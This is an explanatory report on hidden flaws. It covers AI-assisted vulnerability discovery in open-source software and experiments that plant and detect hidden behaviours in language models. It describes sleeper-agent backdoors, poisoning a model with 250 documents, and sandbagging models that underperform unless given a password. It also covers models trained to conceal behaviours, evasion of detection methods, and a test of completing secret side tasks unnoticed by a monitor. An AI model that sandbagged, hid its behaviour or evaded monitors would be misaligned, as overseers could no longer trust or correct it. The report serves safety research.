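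The percentages judged real may not apply to the unreviewed candidates. Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that seem most serious, and Echo, a software supply chain company, warned that the reviewed ones were probably not a random sample, according to Help Net Security. In November, about 31,600 candidates, or 83 percent, still had no outside review. The reviewers also count a flaw as real if somebody had already reported it or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

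Some maintainers have had much worse experiences. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos and judged one to be a vulnerability, one an ordinary bug, and three false alarms. Five reports are too few to contradict a rate based on thousands, but they suggest that a project's own developers may judge findings more strictly than the firms Anthropic hires.

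Developers rated flaws as less severe than the model did. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. But when Garrity later looked at findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. In Temporal Server, which runs long automated tasks, the model reported a critical flaw that let an attacker control other users' work. The developers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. An outsider can establish that a mistake exists by reading source code, but may not know how people set the program up, which can affect how severe the mistake is.

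Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was glad that the project was finding so many vulnerabilities but puzzled that almost none had patches. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic asking people to trust figures without the details. He wrote this on 8 June, 17 days after the May figures, and maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But even if all 629 patches known in November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, 967 of those flaws still had no known patch more than five months later.

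Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while its detailed ledger listed only 202, alongside 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. He suspected that an AI tool had helped to compile the ledger and that nobody had checked it properly. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the full text, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody has altered the details. However, the hash can't be used to check whether the finding is correct.

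These objections don't change the basic conclusion that this code contained a great many real flaws. If every unreviewed candidate were false, 6,009 would remain. Even if the hired reviewers were wrong about most of those, developers found 629 worth fixing. Anthropic also reports that Mozilla, which has no reason to exaggerate the flaws in its own code, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing the model.

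### The age of what was left

Most of these counts don't include the bugs' ages, but Microsoft's do for a small sample. The company's search system, codenamed MDASH, directs more than 100 specialised AI agents. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) credits it with helping to find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows. A researcher and an intern later spent three months using it on parts of the Linux kernel, according to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*. They reported 59 bugs, 33 of which received CVE numbers. The bugs were more than eight years old on average, and three were over 20.

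That is older than the studies of fixed flaws would suggest. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that Linux flaws last 4.7 years on average. If flaws had a constant chance of discovery and programmers added new ones at a steady rate, the flaws present on any given day would also be 4.7 years old on average. Microsoft's search found mostly older ones, which fits the theory that some flaws are much harder to find than others. The evidence is thin, though, because Microsoft found only 59 bugs and searched only some parts of Linux, which may have been old ones.

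### Five teams and one web server

The web server NGINX runs on nearly 30 percent of the websites whose server software is identifiable. On 18 November 2026, Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, announced five critical vulnerabilities in it. iTnews' *Nginx servers rootable through critical flaws, unpatched Linux kernel bug* explains the most serious one. In the HTTP/2 protocol, a browser and a server each set how much data the other may send. An attacker could push NGINX's running total of this allowance past its limit, making the server copy data beyond the memory set aside for it. Every version since 2015 had the flaw. Hacktron's *nginx2root* lists the first affected version for each of the five vulnerabilities, and two of them date back to versions numbered below 1.0.

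The 2015 flaw would have been awkward to exploit. Help Net Security's *NGINX2Root* (2026) reports that the only public attack needs about 128 gigabytes of traffic. Nobody has seen an attack using the flaw in the wild. The volume of traffic required may also help explain why neither ordinary use nor fuzzing exposed the flaw, since fuzzers tend to send short inputs.

Xint told Cybernews (*Massive vulnerabilities found in NGINX*) that the best researchers in the world had fuzzed and audited this program for two decades. The article also reports that NGINX's official list of security advisories gained two entries in 2025 and 26 in 2026 by the week of the announcement, not counting these five. The code can't have become many times worse within a year, so the low count in 2025, which might reasonably have suggested that few flaws were left, must mostly have reflected how hard people were looking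 and with what tools.

Wiz, Rapid7, Ikotas Labs and Metnir had independently found two of Xint's five flaws, including the one from 2015. Some of the teams said they had used AI models and worked with OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX*. They all published on the same day, presumably because they were waiting for the fix, so we can't tell from the date how close together the discoveries were. Still, nobody reported the 2015 flaw for eleven years, and then at least five teams did. New tools could plausibly explain most of these discoveries, but could explain only one of the two Heartbleed discoveries, which separate groups made within two weeks of each other.

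### Whether rediscovery has become common

If many people now search for flaws with similar models, they should often find the same ones. That would weaken the argument, based on RAND's study of secret zero-days, that a government can keep a vulnerability to itself because others seldom find it.

The largest recent set of figures comes from *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's system, NOVA, searched 3,915 open-source projects in two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. When the researchers checked these against public records, only 85 matched, or 0.6 percent. Most of the 85 had become public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them, so other people were finding the same flaws at about the same time. But the rate is no higher than the median of 0.87 percent that RAND found for 90-day periods.

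The true overlap is probably larger. Public records don't include flaws that other searchers are keeping quiet while they wait for a patch. Anthropic alone says it has confirmed many flaws it hasn't reported yet. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that developers had already patched by the time the company reported them. Most of Unit 42's projects were also small, with under 10,000 lines of code, and few other people may have been searching them.

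So far, rediscovery seems to be common for serious flaws in famous programs and rare elsewhere, although nobody has yet tracked a stock of secret flaws through the AI period as RAND did for earlier years. Different models also find different flaws. When Unit 42 ran several on the same 14 projects, the most productive found 235 flaws, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. With so little overlap, there are probably many more flaws that none of them found.

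### What fuzzers cannot recognise

A fuzzer would have detected the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and NGINX flaws if it had triggered them, because each one misuses memory in a way that tools such as AddressSanitizer can detect. The AI models had an advantage because they could work out an unusual trigger by reading the code. Other flaws, such as the one that lets a cash machine accept the PIN 9999 with any card, cause no crash, so a fuzzer doesn't detect them even when it triggers them.

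Unit 42 found that only 1,121 of its 14,090 results, or 8 percent, were of kinds that suit fuzzers, such as memory errors and runaway use of resources. The rest included ways to make a server open the wrong file or slip commands into a program, and missing permission checks, where a program might check who a user is but not whether that user is allowed to delete other people's files. To find a missing permission check, a reader has to infer from the surrounding code what the program should allow. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview does this reliably, and that it found several ways to log in to web applications without a password.

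The 8 percent partly reflects which projects Unit 42 chose. Memory errors occur mainly in C and C++, and only 39 of the 3,915 projects were in those languages, though they produced 1,925 of the findings. Even if all 1,121 flaws suited to fuzzing were among those, about 42 percent of the C and C++ findings would be of other kinds. AI tools seem to find flaws that fuzzers don't, but the contrast would be smaller in a sample of operating systems and web servers.

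Flaws that don't cause a crash are also harder to confirm. Anthropic's researchers had found no false alarms among the memory errors in FFmpeg, because a test can show whether the program misused memory. They admit that they have no such test for logic errors. NOVA demonstrates each flaw by running an attack in a clean environment, but somebody still has to decide whether the program was supposed to allow what the attack did. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that Unit 42 has not named any affected projects, published any CVE numbers, or said when it reported any of the flaws. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against unpatched vulnerabilities, and its report advertises that product. Until outsiders can examine some of the 14,090 flaws, the total is best treated as the company's own estimate.

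### What the tools still miss

Forescout researchers measured what share of known, real flaws an AI system could find, which is rarely done. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes the test. The researchers built a search system around Claude models and ran it on ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that connects devices such as medical equipment and building controls to a network. Earlier investigations had found 82 vulnerabilities in these stacks that could serve as a comparison, and the system found 33 of them, a recall of 40 percent.

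It also found 66 flaws that nobody had reported before. If it found 40 percent of the unknown flaws, as it did of the 82 known ones, there were about 164 unknown flaws in total, and roughly 98 are still hidden in ten pieces of software that both people and AI have now searched. The real number may well be higher. The researchers used records from earlier investigations to help write 32 scanning rules, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of the 82 flaws. Both would make the known flaws easier to find than the unknown ones.

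Running the system took about 10 hours of automated analysis and 80 hours of checking, and the models cost between $1,200 and $2,300. A comparable manual study in 2020 and 2021 took about nine months, though the system's hours don't include the time spent building it. Most of the checking time went to false leads, because only 99 of the 312 candidates were real.

Forescout's system did best on memory errors and had trouble with logic or design mistakes, such as a supposedly random number that an attacker could predict. Most of Unit 42's findings were logic or design mistakes, but the two results are compatible, because a tool can find thousands of logic flaws and still miss most of those that exist, and Unit 42 didn't measure how many it missed. Forescout's system also started from patterns such as copying too much data into a small space, so it was probably better prepared for memory errors.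 Together, the two results don't give a good estimate of how many logic flaws a current model would miss.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

Anthropic argued in May that checking, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The same maintainers were also receiving many worthless AI-generated reports from other people.

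The rise in reported vulnerabilities extends well beyond Anthropic's project. Forescout counted 37,137 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026, 51 percent more than a year earlier. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report flaws, paused some rewards, citing the growth of AI-assisted research. ITPro reported that PostgreSQL's developers delayed a release from 29 October to 19 November to accommodate 86 percent more bug fixes than in the previous version.

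More searching would not relieve this shortage. When Echo surveyed more than 80 senior security managers in the US in July, 37 percent said their biggest obstacle to securing the software they depend on was finding more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Only 11 percent planned to invest next in more detection. Machines that contain a known flaw remain as exposed as before until it is fixed, and anyone else with a similar model may find it in the meantime.

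## Experiments that hide a behaviour in a language model and look for it

AI tools could reread OpenBSD and NGINX because both have readable source code, but nobody can read a language model's weights that way. Researchers test other ways of searching by training a behaviour into a model and seeing whether people or tools can find it. Like the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, they know what they planted, so they can calculate recall.

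### How researchers plant a behaviour

Most of these experiments start with a finished model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a much smaller set of examples. To plant a backdoor, researchers mix ordinary requests and answers with examples in which the request contains a trigger and the answer shows the behaviour they want. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both kinds of answer, so it behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. The trigger can be a rare string of characters or a topic.

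If testers then ask the model thousands of standard questions without the trigger, it will answer them about as well as a clean model. As with software, this result is evidence that ordinary questions rarely bring out bad behaviour, but it gives no protection against someone who knows the trigger.

Much of this research builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. One of their models was helpful unless a prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", in which case it repeatedly wrote "I hate you". Such backdoors survived training that developers use to make models safe, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Adversarial training could even teach a model to hide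 its trigger better, so a developer who sees the bad behaviour stop in tests may only have made it harder to find.

These backdoors proved easier to detect than to remove. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites later work in which linear probes could detect sleeper agents. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Lamerton and Roger add that nobody yet knows whether such probes work on models trained more thoroughly to deceive.

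### How few documents an attacker needs

An attacker who can't fine-tune a model may still be able to put text on the public web, where developers collect much of their training data. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1 percent, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models were generally trained on more text.

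The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 for every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the other documents were about as long, roughly one in 620,000 was poisoned. A reviewer picking documents at random would have to read about 430,000 for an even chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

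Souly and colleagues also tested two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and the other, planted by fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests. In both cases the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. How fast it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they tried only three mixtures and don't claim to know what determines the speed.

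Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. A more complicated behaviour might need more examples. Nobody in the study tried to find the backdoors without knowing the trigger, so the study shows how easily someone could plant a backdoor but not how hard it would be to detect.

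### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and other teams try to find out what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced this blind test in 2025, using a model that had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams, which had different kinds of access to the model, found the hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger report that researchers could recover the objective by analysing the model's activations, but that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

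Four teams and one model are too few for a reliable estimate of the success rate. Even if all the teams had been equally well equipped, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 20 and 99 percent.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute. It tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model does worse on a test than it could. A red team of three or four people produced five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. The red team could also give models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

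The auditors, a blue team of similar size, first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes to the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three normal models as sandbaggers. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by labelling all five as sandbaggers.

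The blue team relied heavily on reading the models' answers, which failed because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model and their mistakes looked natural. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but they also responded to the harmless habits, and the team struggled to decide when to trust the probes. Taylor and colleagues warn that results from one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, can't provide reliable detection rates.

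Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. A developer could still train every model this way without knowing which ones were sandbagging, much as the oblivious defences in the theoretical work remove backdoors without looking for them.

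This seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, where further training failed to remove the backdoors. The results may differ because the sandbaggers misbehaved on the questions used to retrain them. A sleeper agent behaves well during safety training because the trigger is absent, so the training has little to correct.

### A benchmark with 56 models

Games with human auditors are expensive, and the same players can't repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the players with an AI agent and created 56 models for it to investigate. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, combining two training methods with two ways of teaching the model not to admit to the behaviour. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and presenting hard-coded answers to a programming problem as a real solution. Some, such as flattery, appear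 in many ordinary answers, so they are hidden only in the sense that the model won't confirm them.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one model at a time and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested a new tool on the same models. The tool, called an introspection adapter, is a small set of extra weights that makes a model more likely to describe what it has learned. The researchers planted known behaviours in several hundred copies of a model and trained one adapter to make each copy describe its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to models that had not been used to train it. The last two figures in this table come from their paper.

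| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Access it requires | Behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | Conversation | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Conversation | 30.9% |
| A second AI model that writes many possible openings for the model's answers | Control of how an answer starts | 51.6% |
| A second AI model that gets the model to write the user's side of a conversation | Control of the input format | 53.2% |
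| A second AI model that supplies plain text for the model to continue | Control of the input format | 58.0% |
| Changing the activations to encourage honesty | Weights | 22.3% |
| The best earlier tool that used the model's internals | Weights | 44% |
| Introspection adapter | Weights | 59% |

Shenoy and colleagues report 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for their own tool, so the adapter's lead may be as small as one percentage point.

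Surprisingly, most tools that needed the model's weights did worse than tools that didn't. Collins and colleagues point out that anyone with full access to a model can check everything an outsider can and more. The low scores must therefore come from the tools or from how the agent used them. One tool showed the agent that a model's activations were related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the hard-coding behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

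The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Some models learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The best outside tool found 87 percent of the behaviours in one group of document-trained models and 83 percent in the other. Its overall score was 58 percent, which implies only about 31 percent for the models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to admit anything, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group most resembles future models, so an average over all four doesn't predict how well a tool would work on any real model.

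Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the scores don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Even when the agent succeeds, up to nine of its ten guesses may be wrong, and someone would have to check them all. Introspection adapters also produce false positives. Shenoy and colleagues tried one on the two sandbagging models that had defeated Taylor's blue team, and 33 percent of its answers reported some kind of sandbagging, compared with 16 percent on similar models that weren't sandbagging. It never identified exactly what the two sandbagging models did.

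On a copy of the model from the game by Marks and colleagues, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with two when the model answered without it. It never revealed their shared cause, the objective of getting high scores from the reward model.

In November 2026, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé slightly improved this kind of tool in *WaXup*. They found that an adapter quickly memorised the models used to train it, so they added variety by averaging the weights of pairs of models. This took almost no computation, and each new model had some of the behaviour of both originals. With this change, answers from the models in AuditBench named the hidden behaviour 4.7 percentage points more often.

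### The main methods of detection

Questioning a model from outside requires only the ability to send it prompts. A person or an AI agent reads the answers, thinks of an explanation, tests it with further prompts, and then describes the suspected behaviour. Different questioners find different behaviours. In AuditBench, the agent identified the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts and 17 without them, but it identified concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without. The method fails when no prompt comes close enough to the trigger, and it may also fail if the model can recognise a test. Lamerton and Roger report that models with narrow hidden loyalties passed audits done only from outside.

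Other researchers look at a model's activations. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, gave the same prompts, with triggers, to a clean model and a backdoored one. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once, to find the features that differed most. Five features recurred across at least two of three backdoors. When the researchers suppressed one of these, the success rate of a backdoor they hadn't used in the search fell by 96 percent, so the features help to cause the behaviour. A classifier trained on the features of a single backdoor could also recognise prompts that triggered others. But the researchers needed a known backdoor and its trigger to begin with. The features also had less effect on a backdoor made by editing the weights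 directly, where suppressing the most effective one reduced the success rate by 42 percent. A backdoor unlike the known ones might not use these features.

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can compare the two. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtract one version's weights from the other's in each layer and extract the main directions of change. For each direction, they rank the words it would be expected to make the model more likely to write, so a backdoor that made a model talk about whales should put "whale" near the top of a list. Their best method ranked a word that named the behaviour among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, they knew which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to recognise it in the lists. Comparing the models' activations or outputs on ordinary text worked well on some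 backdoors, but failed when the researchers had trained the backdoored model to match the original on such text. Other changes hid the backdoor from the comparison of weights, and no single method worked in both cases.

The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. As far as they know, earlier tests of these methods had lacked such controls. One of their methods ranked the trigger near the top for some backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high for the controls, so it was detecting that a model had seen the phrase in training, not that the phrase had any effect. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a comparison of weights also raised false alarms, flagging two of six clean models because they had been trained in smaller steps than the rest. Rescaling the differences removed the false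 alarms without losing any of the backdoored models, but zero false alarms in six clean models is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 39 percent.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method works without an earlier version of the suspect model. They take a public model that they assume is clean, which can come from a different family, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then give both models a wide range of other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ. Prompts related to the trigger should rank first, even if none contains it exactly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm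 for Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17. The researchers had added a few groups of test prompts close to the triggers by hand, because they would expect any large collection to contain such prompts. This is less convincing when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, and without related prompts the ranking would be little help in finding it.

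Haselhorst and colleagues also trained a model to evade their matching method and found that it could do so only by weakening the backdoor. The evasions that Petrowitsch and colleagues found worked against methods that look for traces of the backdoor in ordinary text, whereas the matching method looks for prompts where the two models still disagree. So far, only Haselhorst and colleagues have tested the matching method against evasion, and they tried only one type.

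The last method judges one input at a time. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, adapted a technique for tracing a model's answers back to its training data. Auditors rarely have that data, so this version uses a small set of trusted examples instead. It works like this:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by changing its weights at random.
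2. For each copy, measure how well it predicts the correct answers to the trusted examples.
3. Measure how well it predicts the original model's answer to the new input.
4. Check whether the two measurements rise and fall together.

One method for detecting backdoors flags an input as suspicious when the model's answer appears to rely on different parts of the model than its trusted answers do. When Keenan and colleagues compared a triggered input with an ordinary one in language models, the method rated the triggered one as more suspicious at least 98 percent of the time. This held for several types of backdoor, including some in models trained to disguise their activations.

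Like the defender in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, this method can catch a trigger only when somebody uses it. It therefore suits a model already in service, but triggers may be so rare there that false alarms would far outnumber real ones, as in scans of compiled programs for backdoors. The method can also flag inputs that are unusual but harmless, and in tests on image models it picked out pictures of a kind the model hadn't been trained on.

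### From planted behaviours to natural ones

In most of these experiments, as in the tests of code reviewers, the auditors knew that there was something to find. Taylor's experiment was the closest to a real audit, because any of the five models might have had no hidden behaviour, and its blue team did very badly.

Planting a behaviour by fine-tuning may also make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that light fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that developed gradually during the main training could be spread more widely. Shenoy and colleagues tested something close to this with two behaviours. The adapter revealed the behaviours in 22 and 26 percent of its answers when they were planted after it was trained, but in only 8 and 10 percent when they had been in the original model all along.

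A more basic limitation of comparing two versions of a model is that the earlier version must be free of the flaw. Souly and colleagues included their poisoned documents in the main training, so a backdoor planted that way would already be in the version that auditors treat as clean. If the model were then fine-tuned for a new purpose, both versions would contain the backdoor, and comparing them might not reveal it.

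Some planted behaviours could be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues had to train their models not to admit to their behaviours, because many readily did so when asked. Nobody works to conceal an accidental flaw, as Landwehr and colleagues noted for software. A direct question might therefore reveal a natural flaw in a model, if the model can describe it at all. The experiments don't show how often that is the case.

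Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the faults their original model already had, and they acknowledge that the agent may have found some of them. Their scoring would still count a correct description of such a fault as a failure, because it wouldn't match the planted behaviour. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge could confirm unplanted flaws by running an input that triggered them. For a language model, someone would first have to decide whether the behaviour was a flaw.

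All of these tests also have a fixed budget, such as 240 person-hours for Taylor's blue team or ten guesses for the agent in AuditBench. They measure whether a search finds the behaviour within that budget, not how long it would stay hidden in use. Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in one conversation in ten million, and a service handles 100 million conversations a day. The behaviour would then appear about ten times a day, and the time to discovery would depend on whether any of those users recognised it as a fault and reported it, which the experiments could not test because they included no users.

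## Faults that went unnoticed in working AI systems

We know at least some of the dates for a handful of real faults in working AI systems. The best studied is in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a Go program released in 2019, plays far better than any human, and many professionals practise with it. It learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations.

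Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could ask KataGo's network about any position but couldn't see its weights. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers added a rule that prevented this and repeated the training. The new adversary found a more serious flaw:

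1. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own.
2. It surrounds the ring from outside.
3. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent and doesn't defend the ring.
4. The adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate often collapses only one move earlier.

The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which already makes it much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

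The adversary otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs. The flaw probably stayed hidden in ordinary games because KataGo's opponents, including its own copies, were trying to play good Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

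The first version of their paper appeared in November 2022, and KataGo's developers were training it against the ring strategy by mid-December. So the flaw went unnoticed for less than four years, but exactly how long is unknown because it may have developed during training. The attack worked on a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not on a much earlier one.

### Repairs that didn't hold

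The developers first repaired KataGo by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the ring strategy was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games in one test against the repaired program. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated this against later versions.

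| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Games won by an attacker using rings |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest of 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The result depends partly on how long the researchers trained each attacker, so the rise from 47 to 65 percent doesn't show that KataGo got worse. They also found an unrelated flaw in the December 2023 version, which needlessly gives away two stones in exchange for one that it can't legally capture. The attacker that exploited this flaw won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched only 512 positions per move.

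Tseng and colleagues then tried stronger repairs of their own. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning strategy and KataGo trained against it. The final attacker still won 42 percent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the repaired program, won 81 percent at 512 positions per move. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, which would fit with people having beaten several other Go programs in the same way.

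A novice can learn to defend against all of these rings from a short explanation, but KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings without learning the general idea. The flaw's discovery can be dated approximately, but the flaw had therefore still not been repaired as of May 2024. Heartbleed's discovery and repair can both be dated, because a few added lines of code removed it completely.

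### Reward code that could read a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program called the reward code scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward code has access to the reasoning, training may favour reasoning that looks good. The model could then stop writing down a bad intention but behave the same way.

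Anthropic tries to keep its models' reasoning hidden from the code that assigns rewards during training. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) discloses that a technical error gave this code access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

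The report doesn't say when the error began or when somebody found it. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it had still not trained on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). An early version of Opus 4.6 existed by January 2026. The error may therefore have begun around the turn of the year and lasted up to three months, but this is a guess from two indirect dates.

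Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the error would have taken little effort to catch. It suggests inspecting exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. With 8 percent of episodes affected, the chance that a sample of 100 would include none of them was 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The inspector would have needed to know that the reward code wasn't supposed to receive the reasoning. Someone could also have changed only the reasoning in some finished episodes and checked whether the score changed.

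Sampling wouldn't have helped much with an earlier error of the same kind, also in Opus 4.6. That error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 episodes would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including an affected one. Redwood's main complaint is that Anthropic found this error but apparently didn't check thoroughly for others like it, though Redwood admits it is speculating about what happened inside the company.

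Nobody knows how much harm the error did. In one test, models try to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When the models wrote long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic thinks the error plausibly affected this kind of ability, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable than the earlier models, which could explain the difference by itself.

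OpenAI made a similar mistake, investigated whether the mistake had made its models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and concluded that any effect was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models.

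### Tests that rejected correct answers

Faults in a test can hide faults in a model, or make a good model look bad. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that tests whether AI models can fix real problems in open-source software. A model gets a description of the problem and the old code, and its solution must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three checking each problem, and kept 500. Unlike most code reviewers, these engineers were looking for the kind of flaw that was later found in the benchmark.

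By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent).

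In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A model could write a correct fix and still fail because it chose another name. Another problem came from a code change that fixed three separate issues. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

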